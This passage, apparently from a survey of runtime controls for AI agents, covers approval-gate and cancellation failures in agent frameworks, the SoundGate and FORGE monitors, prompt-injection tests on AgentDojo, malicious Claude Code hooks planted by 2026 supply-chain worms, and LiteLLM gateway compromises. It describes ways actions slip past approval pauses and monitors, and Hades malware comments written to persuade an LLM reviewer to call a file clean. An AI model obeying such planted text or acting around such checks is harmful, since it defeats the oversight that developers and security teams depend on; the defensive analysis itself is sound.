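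Khan wrote small workflows, each containing one control and one or more harmless test actions, and recorded when each action ran. The tests used no model, so the results reflect only the frameworks' behavior.

| Control | What a user would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Actions wait until the person decides | In all five frameworks with an approval step before the action, another action in the same step ran during the pause |
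| Resuming after approval | Each action happens once | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action that came before the pause; three other frameworks did not |
| Cancellation | Nothing more happens once the run has stopped | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread finished anyway; the JavaScript version of LangGraph had a similar failure |
| Time limit | Nothing more happens after the deadline | Late actions took effect in four frameworks; OpenAI's SDK refused to set a limit on tools it couldn't stop |

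CrewAI has no approval step before an action. It asks for a person's feedback after the tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval results.

The approval failure arises because frameworks run independent parts of a workflow in parallel. A pause holds up its own branch and whatever depends on it, while parallel branches continue. Khan confirmed this with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran, nor did any of the 331 independent actions in later steps. A person can't prevent the failure by responding faster, because the parallel action finishes before the framework can accept a decision.

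Whether this is a bug depends on what behaviour the framework guarantees. Khan found no formal guarantee and inferred the expected behaviour from feature names, vendors' documentation and practical guides. LangGraph does document that it reruns a step from the beginning when a run resumes. But a developer who has read only that a pause stops the run would reasonably expect everything in the run to wait.

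### How often models trigger the failure

The approval failure can occur only when a model or workflow starts several actions in one step. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each. Every task offered one consequential tool, such as one that issues refunds, and two harmless lookup tools. Among the runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o requested it together with a lookup in 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

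The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. However, these three models also failed to combine two harmless lookups when Khan reached them through the same intermediary service, so the service may have caused the low rates. The rate for Llama 3.3 was 8% through a different provider.

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and used the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for a DeepSeek model. The action went ahead whenever a model requested it alongside a lookup.

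That perfect rate is largely a result of the test's design, as Khan acknowledges. The workflow placed the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the approval had been on the same branch as the action, the action would have waited and only the neighbouring lookup would have run. The 215 runs show that live models can trigger the failure in a workflow built this way, but they are a poor guide to how often a refund would bypass an approval step attached to the refund itself.

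Khan's measurements on tau-bench, a third-party benchmark of airline and retail customer service, suggest that the harmful combination is uncommon in ordinary work. GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 turns containing tool calls. Khan recorded the calls before the benchmark's software discarded all but the first in each turn. In 71 turns the model requested at least one consequential change, and none of those turns also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential changes in 9 of its 52 turns with consequential changes, while Claude never requested more than one per turn. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time.

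The task makes a large difference, though. When Khan wrote five tasks that each called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. In tau-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. Nobody has measured how often agents request several changes at once in real deployments. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports of related failures, but none described an action that took effect while a person was deciding.

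These rates may not hold for current agents, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and newer models may combine actions more or less often. The failures in the frameworks don't depend on the model, but they apply to the versions Khan tested in mid-2026, and later releases may fix them.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each consequential action just before it happens. The developer wraps every tool that takes such an action in a short piece of code that requests permission from SoundGate. SoundGate can release the action or hold it for a person to decide. It refuses actions that a person has rejected, that have already happened or that belong to a cancelled run. The framework may still start actions too early, but the wrapper doesn't carry them out until SoundGate releases them.

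When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no consequential action took effect during a pause. SoundGate also stopped every failure that Khan attempted to repair across the six frameworks. Khan then ran 20 tau-bench retail episodes with SoundGate and 20 without it. SoundGate approved legitimate changes automatically, and all 20 went through with a typical delay of about a millisecond. Task scores differed in eight episodes, and were higher with SoundGate in three of them. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

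Khan also used formal verification on the core of SoundGate, which is small enough to allow it. Randomised tests had already found a way to release the same action twice, but verification uncovered a defect they had missed: a late rejection could leave an action recorded as both released and rejected. The proofs cover a model of the program's logic. Khan compared that model with the running code over 12 million test operations and found no disagreement. SoundGate's core comes closer than the hooks inside a large framework to meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify.

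SoundGate still protects only the tools that a developer connects to it. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every consequential tool in an application, and one forgotten tool can act without permission. Khan therefore also used the operating system to restrict a tool's process so that its only network connection led to SoundGate. When a forgotten tool then tried to reach an outside service, it produced an error that a developer will notice, instead of silently bypassing SoundGate. File writes and communication between local programs need further restrictions, which Khan tested separately.

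### One monitor for framework calls and network requests

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built for the policies described earlier, addresses part of the same coverage problem inside the agent's software. It wraps the functions that LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and the Langroid toolkit use to run tools, as well as two common Python libraries for making web requests. If a tool's code contacts a website directly, that request goes to the same monitor as an ordinary tool call.

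The wrapper suspends each action while the monitor evaluates it. The monitor decides only after its record includes all the messages and tool results that led to the action. Otherwise it might approve an email before the record shows that the agent had just read a confidential file. The guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy holds only if every relevant action reaches the monitor and the monitor's record is accurate.

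The checks are fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent. On a newer version of tau-bench, FORGE increased running time by less than 7% and model costs by less than 4%. Average success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because a refusal with an explanation let the agent correct its mistake. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on those tasks with FORGE than without it.

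Defending against prompt injection reduced the agent's usefulness more. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, using a GPT-4o agent that already had a simple defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy reduced successful attacks to 0.6% and success on legitimate tasks to 33.2%. Because both policies ran on the same monitor, much of the lost usefulness came from the choice of rules.

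Some of the remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. FORGE also doesn't cover all network traffic. It wraps the web libraries, and Palumbo and colleagues say in their limitations section that this excludes code that communicates without them. An appendix to the same paper makes the stronger claim that wrapping these libraries ensures that actions can't bypass the monitor.

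Toyoda and colleagues classify FORGE as a policy engine inside the harness. In their analysis, such engines check five of the 15 paths and miss direct network connections. They relied on documentation and did not run FORGE. Its wrappers around the web libraries should catch some of those connections, so the classification may understate its coverage.

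## Hooks in coding agents, and the worms that planted them

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its hooks from settings files. A company can use these files to block dangerous commands on every developer's machine. But a software project can also include a settings file, and everyone who downloads the project then gets its hooks. In 2026 attackers released several worms (programs that spread themselves from one victim to the next), some of which added malicious hooks to other people's projects.

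### What Claude Code hooks do

A hook in Claude Code runs a handler at a particular moment in the session, and an optional filter can narrow when it runs. Anthropic lists more than 30 such moments. A hook at the start of a session can prepare it, for example by giving the model a list of recent code changes. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, and one that runs afterwards can log the result. The handler is often a command on the user's machine, but it can also be a web service, a tool server, a prompt to a language model or a second agent.

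Anthropic's main example is a hook meant to stop the agent from deleting whole folders. When the model requests a shell command that matches the hook's filter, Claude Code passes the command to a short script, which searches it for a folder deletion. If the script finds one, it returns a refusal, and Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

If the filter doesn't match, the script never runs. Anthropic's Windows version of the example has to name two shell tools, because a filter for one would leave the other unchecked.

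### Where hooks come from

| Where someone defines the hook | Where it applies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User settings | All of one person's projects on one machine | The user |
| Project settings | The project, for everyone who opens it | Anyone who can commit changes to the project |
| Local project settings | One project on one machine | The user |
| Managed settings | The whole organisation | Administrators |
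| A plugin | Wherever the plugin is enabled | The plugin's author |
| A skill (packaged instructions for a task) or subagent file | The rest of the session, or while the subagent runs | The file's author |

Claude Code combines the hooks from all levels and lets none override another, so a project can add hooks but cannot remove the organisation's. Users have a setting that turns hooks off, but it disables managed hooks only if an administrator sets it. This meets part of Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, since an attacker who controls a project can't delete the organisation's hooks.

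An attacker can still add a malicious hook alongside the company's own. Claude Code runs a hook's command itself, without a request from the model, so a company hook that inspects tool calls would probably never receive that command. The malicious hook could therefore run even when all the company's hooks were working correctly.

### Gemini CLI, Cursor and Codex

*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) compares how one of the worms attacked different coding tools. Fogel works at Pillar, which sells monitoring for coding agents. In Google's Gemini CLI, as in Claude Code, a project's settings can include a hook that runs when a session starts. For the Cursor editor, the worm instead planted a standing instruction telling the model to run the malicious program. This is a form of prompt injection and fails if the model refuses, whereas a hook doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

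The worm searched for the settings or instruction files of 14 AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, though Fogel does not specify which method it used for Codex. Administrators can set a central policy for both Codex and Claude Code, and PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* provides ready-made policies for each. The worm also used a feature of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that runs a task automatically when someone opens a folder, so it could also infect developers who used no AI agent.

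### Settings that took effect before consent

Months before the worms, researchers at the security company Check Point found that Claude Code acted on some project settings too early. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the researchers began reporting to Anthropic in July 2025 and made public on 25 February 2026.

The first flaw was that Claude Code ran a project's hooks without separate approval once the user agreed to trust the project. The trust prompt, which appears when a user opens a new project, included a warning that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and ordinary shell commands did require approval. Donenfeld and Vanunu expected the same for hooks, but their harmless test hook ran as soon as they accepted the prompt.

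Anthropic then wrote a clearer warning, which also covered the tool servers that a project can configure Claude Code to start. But the project's own settings could approve those servers in advance, and when they did, the test command ran while the trust question was still on the screen.

The last flaw exposed the user's API key, the credential that identifies an account to the model provider. Project settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, so a malicious project could have directed them to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the question. With the key, the attacker could have run up charges and read and changed files that the victim's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

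| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Public record | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran without a clear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Advisory, 29 August 2025 | A more explicit warning when a user opens an untrusted project |
| Tool servers started before the user answered | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 | Servers wait for the user's approval, whatever the project's settings |
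| Claude Code sent the API key before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 | No requests until the user has agreed |

The CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Donenfeld and Vanunu call the vulnerabilities critical but give no numerical severity scores. They demonstrated the flaws with their own test projects and reported no real attacks.

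The second and third fixes make Claude Code wait for an answer. The first only improves the wording of the question, so a user who agrees to trust a project still allows its hooks to run. Anthropic told Check Point that it was planning more detailed controls.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the Guardrails AI package

On 11 May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud hit npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), the malware ran when someone installed a package. It stole credentials for cloud services, npm and the code-hosting site GitHub, then published infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026)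 reports that the worm spread to more than 170 packages.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no sign that the attackers had altered code delivered to Grafana Labs' users.

TanStack's advisory describes credential theft during installation and does not mention hooks. Researchers documented those in the related attacks of June and August.

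The May campaign also reached a tool for overseeing AI. Guardrails AI is a Python package that developers use to check the inputs and outputs of language models. Its maintainers confirmed the compromise in an advisory, which appears in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). An attacker uploaded version 0.10.1 to PyPI, the main Python package registry, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, less than six hours after the TanStack attack. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the package. The severity score in the advisory is 9.6 out of 10.

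Google's open-source security team attributed the malicious version to the same worm and to a group called TeamPCP, in its entry in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026). The security company Gurucul reports that, according to the maintainers, the attack started when someone stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to trigger automated jobs across the organisation's repositories.

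The maintainers found no requests from the malicious version to their own servers, and no evidence that user data had leaked through their systems. This is limited reassurance, because a credential stealer would normally send stolen credentials to the attacker instead. A developer who installed the package to make an agent safer could have lost the credentials to everything that agent used. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it.

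### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The malicious TanStack packages also carried valid provenance attestations, which are meant to expose tampering. TanStack confirms that the attackers published the packages through the project's legitimate release identity, without changing its release process. Its advisory does not mention the attestations, but SLSA, which sets standards for them, confirms that they were valid and correctly named TanStack's repository and normal build process. saltdata, a data-engineering blog, reports that TanStack's follow-up also said provenance had worked as advertised.

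The attackers had run their code inside that build process. They submitted a proposed change, and an automated job ran it with the project's own access. The code contaminated a store of files, and when the release job later reused them, it took the job's identity token from memory. The attestations were therefore accurate and did not reveal the attack.

Some reports said these attestations met SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA says they did not. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent builds from contaminating one another or reaching the signing credentials, and npm's built-in provenance guarantees only Level 2. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route. SLSA also points out that both jobs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so a simpler measure, an alert for packages published by failed jobs, could have revealed the attack within minutes.

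### Miasma and Hades

By June security companies were tracking a family of related worms. According to Zscaler, an attack on Red Hat's packages on 1–2 June was followed by a wave that used editor settings on 5 June and the Hades campaign on 8 June. The earlier June attacks belong to a strain called Miasma. Fogel treats Hades as Miasma's successor and describes the two largely together, so reports that use the two names often overlap.

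StepSecurity discovered and named Hades after finding malware in *ensmallen*, a Python package for machine learning on graphs. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package. Fogel counts roughly 37 releases in this part of the campaign, mostly of packages for biology and graph analysis.

The hooks are best documented in five repositories belonging to Ionut-Cristian Florescu, a software developer who decrypted and analysed the malware. Miasma made the same changes, in six files, to all five repositories within 49 seconds. One file contained the malicious program, and the other five existed only to start it from whichever of several tools the next developer used.

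Microsoft was the largest known victim, with 73 affected repositories. Zscaler and Dataminr, which monitors online threats, describe these repositories as disabled, and some may not have contained a hook. Fogel also tracked two hijacked GitHub accounts holding about 88 encrypted bundles of stolen credentials, though the true number is probably higher because both accounts went offline during the investigation.

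Hades also attacked automated reviewers. Security teams increasingly ask a language model whether a suspicious file is safe, and the malware opened with a comment addressed to such a model. One version was meant to persuade the model to declare the file clean, and another to make a safety-trained model refuse to analyse it. The attackers could write these comments without knowing which model a company used. Fogel recommends pairing language models with conventional scanners, which don't take instructions from the files they examine.

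In early June someone released the Miasma toolkit publicly. Dataminr notes that Mini Shai-Hulud had also been released publicly less than a month before. Similar code in a later attack is therefore weak evidence that the same people carried it out.

### The keyv compromise

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a small JavaScript library for storing data. Few people install keyv deliberately, but it is a component of ESLint, a very common tool for checking JavaScript code. The security company Cycode reconstructed the timing from public records. The attacker first changed the keyv repository at 09:02 UTC, added malicious hooks at 09:04 and published the infected package at 09:35.

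TNW's *Upwind first to report malicious Keyv release* credits the security company Upwind with the first report. Another company, Socket, did the main technical analysis, according to Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center. Within hours the worm had used stolen npm tokens to infect hundreds of other packages. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) collected the counts from three security companies:

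| Company | Infected packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Aikido | At least 434 | 1,381 |
| JFrog | More than 428 | More than 1,700 |
| SafeDep | 444 | 2,234 |

The companies roughly agree on the number of packages, but their version counts differ, partly because some versions disappeared before anyone could scan them. SafeDep recovered 550 of these from records of past releases. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) gives Aikido's package count as 868, exactly twice the figure in the table, so one of the two reports probably contains a counting error.

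The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) puts the affected packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. The number of infected machines is unknown but must be far smaller, because the malicious versions were new and many downloads are automatic repeats. npm 12 and later do not run a package's installation scripts by default, which stops this worm from starting during installation.

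The infected keyv release also had a valid attestation. Marinho and WorkOS both explain that the attacker had put the malicious code into the official repository, and the normal process then built the package from it.

### Why removing the package did not remove the hook

The worms put their hooks in the project's settings, which developers store with the source code. A package manager removes a package by deleting it from the folder of downloaded components. Hive Security (2026) points out that this leaves the settings unchanged.

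Suppose Maya installs an infected package on Monday. The worm steals her GitHub token and adds a hook to every repository she can change, including one she shares with Tom. On Tuesday their company removes the package from all its machines. On Wednesday Tom downloads the shared repository and starts his coding agent in it. The hook runs the malware again, and the worm can now use Tom's credentials to reach repositories Maya couldn't access.

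The keyv attack put hooks in the official repository, so opening the source code in Claude Code or VS Code could start the malware even if nobody had installed the package. Downloading the code was harmless by itself. As Marinho notes, this put at risk the security engineers who downloaded keyv to investigate the attack, and any AI agent they asked to look at it. A company that checked only who had installed the package would have missed these people. According to Aikido's data, the worm also added its files to as many as 50 branches (parallel versions of the code) in each repository. Cleaning only the main branch could therefore leave dozens of copies.

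Replacing a stolen GitHub token could cause the user to lose files, because Hades installed a program that regularly checked whether the token still worked and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Marinho reports a similar program in the keyv worm, except that the attacker could choose what it did and change this remotely. JFrog found the installer for that program but no sign that the malware ever ran it, and it advised against reporting the program as active without evidence from an infected machine.

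Checking for the program first makes sense on either view. Marinho advises disconnecting the machine from the network, which also prevents the program from detecting that the token has stopped working. The next steps are to save the evidence, remove the malware and its hooks, and only then replace the credentials. Marinho would rebuild build servers from scratch, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

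### Workspace trust prompts

According to WorkOS, VS Code leaves automatic tasks off by default, asks once per workspace whether to allow them, and never runs them in a workspace that the user has not trusted. Fogel and Marinho omit this step and write as though opening an infected project was enough to run the malware. Claude Code has its own warning, which Anthropic strengthened after Check Point's first report. On an up-to-date machine, the malware could probably run only in a project that the developer had already trusted or was willing to trust when asked.

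To accept the trust prompt, developers confirm that they trust the people who wrote the project. Many would have done so for a colleague's repository, but the worm made its changes with that colleague's stolen credentials. Fogel adds that developers accept these prompts by reflex, and that companies routinely turn them off on automated build and test servers because nobody is there to answer them.

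If the tool asks only once, a developer who approved a project in July has presumably also approved the hook that a worm adds in August. A prompt that showed each hook and reappeared whenever its text changed would be safer, although frequent prompts would encourage people to click through them. Fogel recommends that toolmakers require an explicit decision before running hooks that come with a project, and that agents ask before pushing changes to other repositories. The second measure limits only the agent, so malware that already has the developer's token can still contact GitHub directly.

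### Allowing only the organisation's hooks

Administrators can avoid depending on each developer's answer. A managed setting in Claude Code blocks hooks from users, projects and ordinary plugins, but allows the organisation's own hooks and those in plugins the organisation requires. Companies can distribute such settings through their device-management systems or as files in system folders, which an ordinary user account normally can't change. With this setting on, Claude Code would ignore the hooks that these worms planted.

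The setting also restricts other features that could let a project or user run a command, such as a customised status line, and disables plugins that run a command to fetch themselves. Administrators can separately list the web addresses to which hooks may send data. That list applies to hooks that call a web service, but would not stop a hook that runs a local program with its own network access.

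The protection covers only Claude Code. The same infected repository can still contain a VS Code task and an instruction for Cursor, so a company needs a control for each tool its developers use. Teams also lose useful project hooks, such as those for automatic formatting, unless an administrator approves them centrally. WorkOS doubts that most teams have turned the setting on.

A company that uses managed hooks would have to protect both the settings and the scripts that the hooks run, because an attacker who can't change the settings may still be able to change a script if it is in a folder that any program can modify. The management system is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can install a hook on every developer's machine at once.

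### Reviewing settings as code

WorkOS and Fogel recommend treating agent settings as executable code. A change to a project's hooks would then need the same approval as a change to the program. An automated scan can also raise an alert when a new hook appears on any branch.

These changes are hard to catch in review because the attackers disguised them. In keyv, the settings for Claude Code started a program stored in the VS Code folder, and the VS Code settings started one in the Claude folder. A reviewer who looked for either program in the same folder as the settings that started it would not have found it. The worm labeled its changes as routine configuration updates and often listed Claude as their author. One commit carried GitHub's "verified" badge. GitHub signs changes made through its website or programming interface, but lets the person making them enter any name as the author.

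A review rule also doesn't help if attackers can bypass the review. In keyv, the attacker used the maintainer's account to add the malicious changes directly to the main branch. To prevent this, the hosting platform would have to reject any change that a second person had not approved, including changes from the owner. SLSA's newer standard for source code covers this step by recording whether such protections were active when someone made a change. Small projects with a single maintainer have no second person to approve changes, even though thousands of other packages can depend on theirs.

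Fogel advises reading a project's agent settings before opening it in any AI tool, since afterwards the hook may already have run. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes how Claude Code can log or block changes to settings during a session, but a hook that arrived with the download requires no such change. A developer can inspect the files on the hosting site, or open the project on a disposable machine that holds no credentials.

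## The LiteLLM gateway and its two compromised releases

A coding-agent hook runs on one developer's machine, while a gateway can carry a whole company's model traffic. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, on PyPI. In March they used stolen publishing credentials. In October they took over LiteLLM's own release process, which built and signed the malicious version as it would a normal release.

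### One server for every model

Model providers expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM translates between them, so a program written for OpenAI's format can call more than 100 models, according to LiteLLM's documentation. It can also retry a failed request or send it to a different provider. Developers can use LiteLLM as a library in their own program, or run it as a separate server that many programs share.

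The server keeps the company's provider keys in a database. Teams get their own keys, which work only at the gateway, and an administrator can give each key a budget, a list of permitted models and a set of guardrails. If a team's key leaks, the administrator can cancel it without changing the provider accounts.

This makes the gateway a convenient place for a monitor. In *LiteLLM*, the engineer setevoy (2026) describes a company whose services already sent their requests through LiteLLM. The company wanted to copy some of this traffic to models on its own hardware and have another model score their answers, and it could do so at the gateway without changing each service.

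The same design puts many secrets in one place. Anyone who breaks into the server can take the keys to every model account behind it, as a Korean summary of the October attack, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), points out. The stored conversations may be just as sensitive.

LiteLLM is also far too large, and changes far too often, for the complete analysis that Anderson wanted for a monitor. It releases a new version about once a week and, according to its monthly updates, had 583 bug fixes in September 2026 and 426 in October.

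### Harm without an attacker

Some of LiteLLM's failures involved no attacker. On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its guardrail logging could expose credentials. Companies can write their own guardrails for LiteLLM, and LiteLLM logs what these return. If a guardrail returned the entire request, the log could include the request's headers in readable form, and one of these headers usually contains the caller's key.

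The keys could then appear in spending records, which some administrators can read, and in traces, which anyone with access to the company's telemetry can read. Model calls kept working normally, so users had no reason to suspect a problem. LiteLLM rated the severity as high and listed the duration as unknown. Installing the fix would not remove keys from traces that a company had already stored, so the company would also have to replace the keys.

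In July, a LiteLLM update changed the order of the model's input. Providers use prompt caching to reduce the cost of resending a conversation with each model call. If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its earlier processing up to the first difference and charges less for that part.

Claude Code had begun to place some system messages, which carry instructions from the software, among the other messages in a conversation. LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 moved these messages to the top when they forwarded requests to Amazon's Bedrock service. If Claude Code added a system message after the fortieth message, LiteLLM would move it above all 40. The new request would then differ from the previous one almost from the start, so the provider would have to process the 40 messages again.

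The problem lasted from 4 to 10 July. For the customers who reported it, the share of requests served from the cache fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled for the same usage. The requests still succeeded and LiteLLM found no effect on the correctness of the answers, so the lower cache rate and higher bills were the only symptoms.

Deliberate tampering could be just as hard to notice. A change near the start of the input breaks the cache, so a falling cache hit rate might reveal it. But the rate would barely change if an attacker inserted the same text into every request or added text only at the end.

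In September, code meant to protect credentials contributed to an outage. LiteLLM keeps a record of each failed attempt to reach a model, and an August update passed these records through a function that hides credentials. The function copied the records in a way that roughly doubled their size with every retry, so ten retries would make them about a thousand times larger. One customer's provider kept failing while a shared data store was unreachable. A single process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the operating system shut down dozens of others. LiteLLM had merged a fix on 3 September but left it out of the stable version it released two days later.

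When every agent depends on one server, outages like this make failing open more attractive. LiteLLM's guardrails used to return an error to the caller if they couldn't run. The *v1.83.3-stable* release notes describe an option to log the failure and let the request continue, which LiteLLM recommends where availability matters more than enforcement. A company that chooses this option needs someone to read the logs, since nothing else will show that the guardrail has stopped working.

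### The compromise of 24 March

The March attack began with a compromised copy of Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how the compromised copy exposed the project.

LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to an exact version, so its build process installed the compromised one. Every build step shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read those credentials even though it did not need them.

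The attackers used the credentials to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. They left LiteLLM's public source code unchanged. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats a mismatch between a package and its source as a warning sign. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

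According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a mistake in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch. This led FutureSearch's researchers to discover the attack at 11:48. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated posts and used a maintainer's account to close it. They had no control over PyPI's own reporting form, which 13 users used to report the package.

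The malicious releases reached people who installed LiteLLM without pinning its version, including some who got it only because another package, such as an agent framework, installed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (August 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

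### How many people installed it

Published figures for the length and size of the March attack differ by a factor of two or more:

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from upload to quarantine | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | 46,996 (an unofficial count) | Over 119,000 (PyPI) |

The higher figures come from PyPI's *Incident Report* and are probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. A forty-minute period starting at 10:39 would have ended at 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, which fits the time of that discovery much better. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, nearly half an hour later than PyPI's figures imply. The lower download count may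 cover only the forty-minute period.

A company that relied on the 40-minute figure to check whether the attack had affected it would have wrongly cleared a machine that installed LiteLLM at noon. LiteLLM was more cautious and advised users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

PyPI also used its figures to estimate how many installations were unpinned. Unpinned installations fetch the newest version, so they would have received the malware during the attack, while pinned ones would have kept fetching an older version.

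1. More than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is about 780 a minute.
2. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this is between about 1,490 and 1,980 a minute. PyPI uses a figure of about 1,700.
3. Dividing 780 by 1,700 gives 46%. The ends of the range give 39% and 52%, which PyPI rounds to between 40% and 50%.

PyPI's estimate assumes that installations that morning ran at the weekly average. The attack took place on a Tuesday, so if weekday traffic is higher than average, the unpinned share would be lower than estimated. Downloads also overstate the number of victims, because an automated build server may install the same package many times a day.

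### Cooldowns, lock files and trusted publishing

PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore any version published in the last few days. The three-day cooldown in PyPI's example would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI quarantined the March versions within three hours and stopped serving the October version in under two hours. It would also have blocked a malicious version of telnyx, another package the March attackers compromised, which was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

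A cooldown works only if someone finds the malware during the delay. In March, someone found it because an ordinary installation crashed. If everyone waited, accidental discoveries like this would happen later. But security researchers scan new packages without waiting. Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises combining them with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

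A lock file records the exact version of every package an application uses, along with a hash of each file. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. Recording version numbers alone would have protected against the LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious releases had new numbers. The hashes also protect against someone replacing the files of an existing version.

PyPI recommends that maintainers use trusted publishing. A conventional token works until someone cancels it, so a thief can use it months later. With trusted publishing, the build service proves its identity to PyPI for each release and receives a token that soon expires. Users can also check whether a release came through the project's normal process. The March packages did not, so this measure directly addresses that attack.

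### The hardening after March

LiteLLM paused its releases for six days. It replaced its credentials and compared 20 earlier packages and 20 container images with their source code. All 40 matched. On 30 March, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* introduced a new release process with trusted publishing, signed container images and a separate repository for releases.

LiteLLM also paid outside specialists to audit the gateway and started offering rewards for reports of security flaws. When the worm of 11 May infected a package from the AI company Mistral, LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that package.

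Meanwhile, LiteLLM was building Agent Platform, a new product that ran coding agents. Dholakia and Jaffer called it the company's "biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*, published on 26 May. The next day, someone at the company accidentally put the platform's master key in a public repository.

### The compromise of 21 October

LiteLLM noticed the mistake quickly and removed the file, but nobody revoked the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to this omission.

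The Agent Platform needed access to GitHub so its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account of the person who owned the company's GitHub organisation. That token gave access to every repository, far more than the agents needed. On 10 October an attacker used the old master key to enter the platform and took the token. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because the owner had already passed that check when creating the token.

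The attacker then added automated jobs to LiteLLM's repositories to collect other secrets, and obtained two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of these jobs from 11 days before the malicious release. An alert about unfamiliar jobs during that time could have prevented the release.

To publish the malware, the attacker proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository. The proposal failed because few people could approve changes to the release repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

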